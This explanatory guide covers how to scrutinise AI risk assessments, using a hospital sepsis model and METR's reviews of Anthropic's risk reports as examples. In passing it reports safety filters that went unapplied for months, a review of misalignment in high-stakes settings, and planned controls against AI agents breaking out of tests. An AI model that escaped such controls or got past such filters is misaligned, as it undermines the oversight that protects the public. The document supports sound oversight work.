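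The reviewer can check whether the hazard search was thorough by asking a second group to search without seeing the first list. Suppose the vendor lists 30 hazards and the hospital's own staff list 20, including 12 of the vendor's. The staff then found 40% of the vendor's hazards. If their 20 hazards are also 40% of all the hazards, the total is 50. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again. The true number of missing hazards is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious ones. The calculation is worthless if both groups worked from the same published list.

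Controls need the most scrutiny, because a control can work in tests and be switched off in practice. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic went eleven months without those filters on its exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. A reviewer should therefore ask which routes into the system a control covers, as well as how well it performs. Suppose the sepsis vendor's code check catches 95% of unknown codes in tests, but in practice a tenth of them arrive through an old data link that bypasses it. The check then catches only 85.5% of unknown codes, and 14.5% get through, almost three times the 5% expected from the tests.

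Even large AI companies often don't name an owner for risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% for involving internal auditors. If an assessment does name an owner, it is worth asking when that person last delayed or changed a release.

### What the early frameworks left out

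Some assessments are poor because the form itself is poor, even though the assessors answered it faithfully. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines 16 frameworks collected in November 2022. Nine came from government bodies, six from non-governmental organisations and one from Microsoft.

Thirteen of the frameworks set out steps to follow, and all 13 relied on questionnaires or checklists. The other three, including the August 2022 version of NIST's framework, gave more general guidance. Xia and colleagues warn that questionnaires depend on the judgement and biases of whoever fills them in, and that the method behind an answer matters as much as the answer. Two of the tools, from the EU and Canada, calculated results automatically. Automatic scores still depend on what the team entered, even though they can look objective.

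Five of the 16 frameworks clearly specified measures to reduce risk, seven mentioned such measures without specifying them, and four left them out. Only two covered the risks that a measure creates or leaves in place, both very briefly. The one from New South Wales includes the question "Are there any residual risks?", which a team can answer with just "no".

That omission was surprising, since ISO 31000 had warned in 2018 that treating one risk can create another. For example, if the sepsis vendor's code check sends nurses a warning for every unknown code, it adds to the alerts they have already begun to ignore.

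The study also found that only three of the frameworks considered the people who buy AI systems, even though buyers often have to judge a system they did not build.

Later documents have corrected some of these weaknesses. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system, and the draft standard prEN 18228 has providers verify that their controls work. NIST's generative AI profile links measures to particular risks. For medical devices, ISO/TS 24971-2 gives advice on monitoring and retraining after release. But most assessments still depend heavily on what the developer chooses to test and disclose, even if the developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

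### Agreement, compliance and effect

Two competent assessors should reach similar conclusions about the same system, but the percentage of judgments on which they agree can overstate their consistency. Suppose two people each judge the same 50 hazards, and each accepts 40 and rejects 10. They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%, but both reject only five of the 15 hazards that at least one of them rejected. They would be expected to agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

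Real raters have done better than that, but not well enough for a reviewer to rely on one person's judgement. In the study of the AI Act by Schnitzer and colleagues, kappa was only 0.61 on the most important question, and classifying legal text is probably easier than rating the risks of a working system. A hospital can check agreement cheaply by having two people rate the same evidence, without seeing the vendor's ratings, and comparing their results.

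There is less evidence on whether companies do what their assessments promise. Xia and colleagues, like Stelling and colleagues, assessed documents but did not check whether organisations followed them. Cases such as Anthropic's missing filters show that a control can lapse for months, but not how often this happens. A regulator could measure this by taking 50 assessments, picking one promised control from each and asking to see it working.

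The evidence on whether frameworks reduce harm is even weaker. Xia and colleagues called the frameworks' effectiveness unclear, and NIST released its own framework in 2023 without evidence that it makes systems safer.

This is very difficult to study when the harms are rare. Suppose 25 hospital groups use a framework and 25 do not, and each group without one has a one-in-50 chance of a serious failure each year. If the framework halves that chance, there will be 0.75 failures a year across all 50 groups, and two thirds of them will occur in the groups without a framework. If it makes no difference, half will occur in those groups. With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for a fall in the model's performance, researchers would need about 73 failures to tell these two results apart, and that many would take almost a century to occur. Researchers would do better to count something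 common, such as missed sepsis cases. Until somebody does, a buyer should treat the use of a framework as a sign of effort and ask for separate evidence that the system is safe.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

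One answer can matter a lot in a small survey. If ten people answer and all say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 26%. If one of those "no" answers was a blank counted as a no, and that person would have said yes, the limit rises to 39%.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Other reviewers could also judge a conclusion separately from the file submitted to support it. A hospital might believe that the sepsis model is safe because it has worked well elsewhere, and still tell the vendor that the file does not show that the model is safe. Otherwise the vendor will submit the same kind of file for the next version, which will have no record elsewhere.

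The August report was harder to judge. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two, while the private one put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. In effect, the public wording understated the acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

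In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The result of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the limit of 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's own estimate for October was about two, and it said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. A reviewer who sees a result just under a limit should ask for the range and what the company would do if the true figure were just over.

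METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. By then, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had gone further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as saying that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Anthropic has responded mainly to the larger assessment that METR published on the same day. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a UK parliamentary committee in a letter on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with that assessment. She declined to give the committee the unredacted version and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. She did not address METR's criticism of the August report.

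### Access, redaction and payment

METR had no reason to make Anthropic's models look safe in order to sell them, and it noticed faults that the company had missed or played down. But an outside reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show, and the terms of METR's reviews varied a great deal within three months. In September, METR made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. METR had the broadest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

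| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact it or veto publication, though it made no redactions |
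| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information |

Even the November assessment had limits. METR relied on documents and conversations with staff and never tried the unreleased models itself, though it had not asked to. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern when the evidence is about how to speed up AI research. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement more than would be ideal, as METR acknowledged.

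METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Buyers can ask for a similar list. A sepsis vendor may have good reasons to withhold its training records, but its reviewer should be free to say whether the conclusion depends on them.

How an assessor is paid can affect both its independence and the size of its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money for the November assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (credit for using its models). METR had no fee to lose, but it still depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access. Unpaid work also limits the size of a review. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

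### The White House deadlines

Six companies have now agreed to bring in auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in early December:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
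- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant partly to prevent models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. That would cover AI agents that break out of a test.

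The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards for the auditor to check. If the company writes those standards itself, the auditor could confirm that the company meets them without asking whether they are strict enough. The auditor would also have a commercial reason not to ask, since the company can usually replace it.

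A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the work. A hospital can also choose the reviewer and pay the fee itself before it signs a contract, when the vendor is most eager to please. At that point it can also require the vendor to list every document it refused to hand over.
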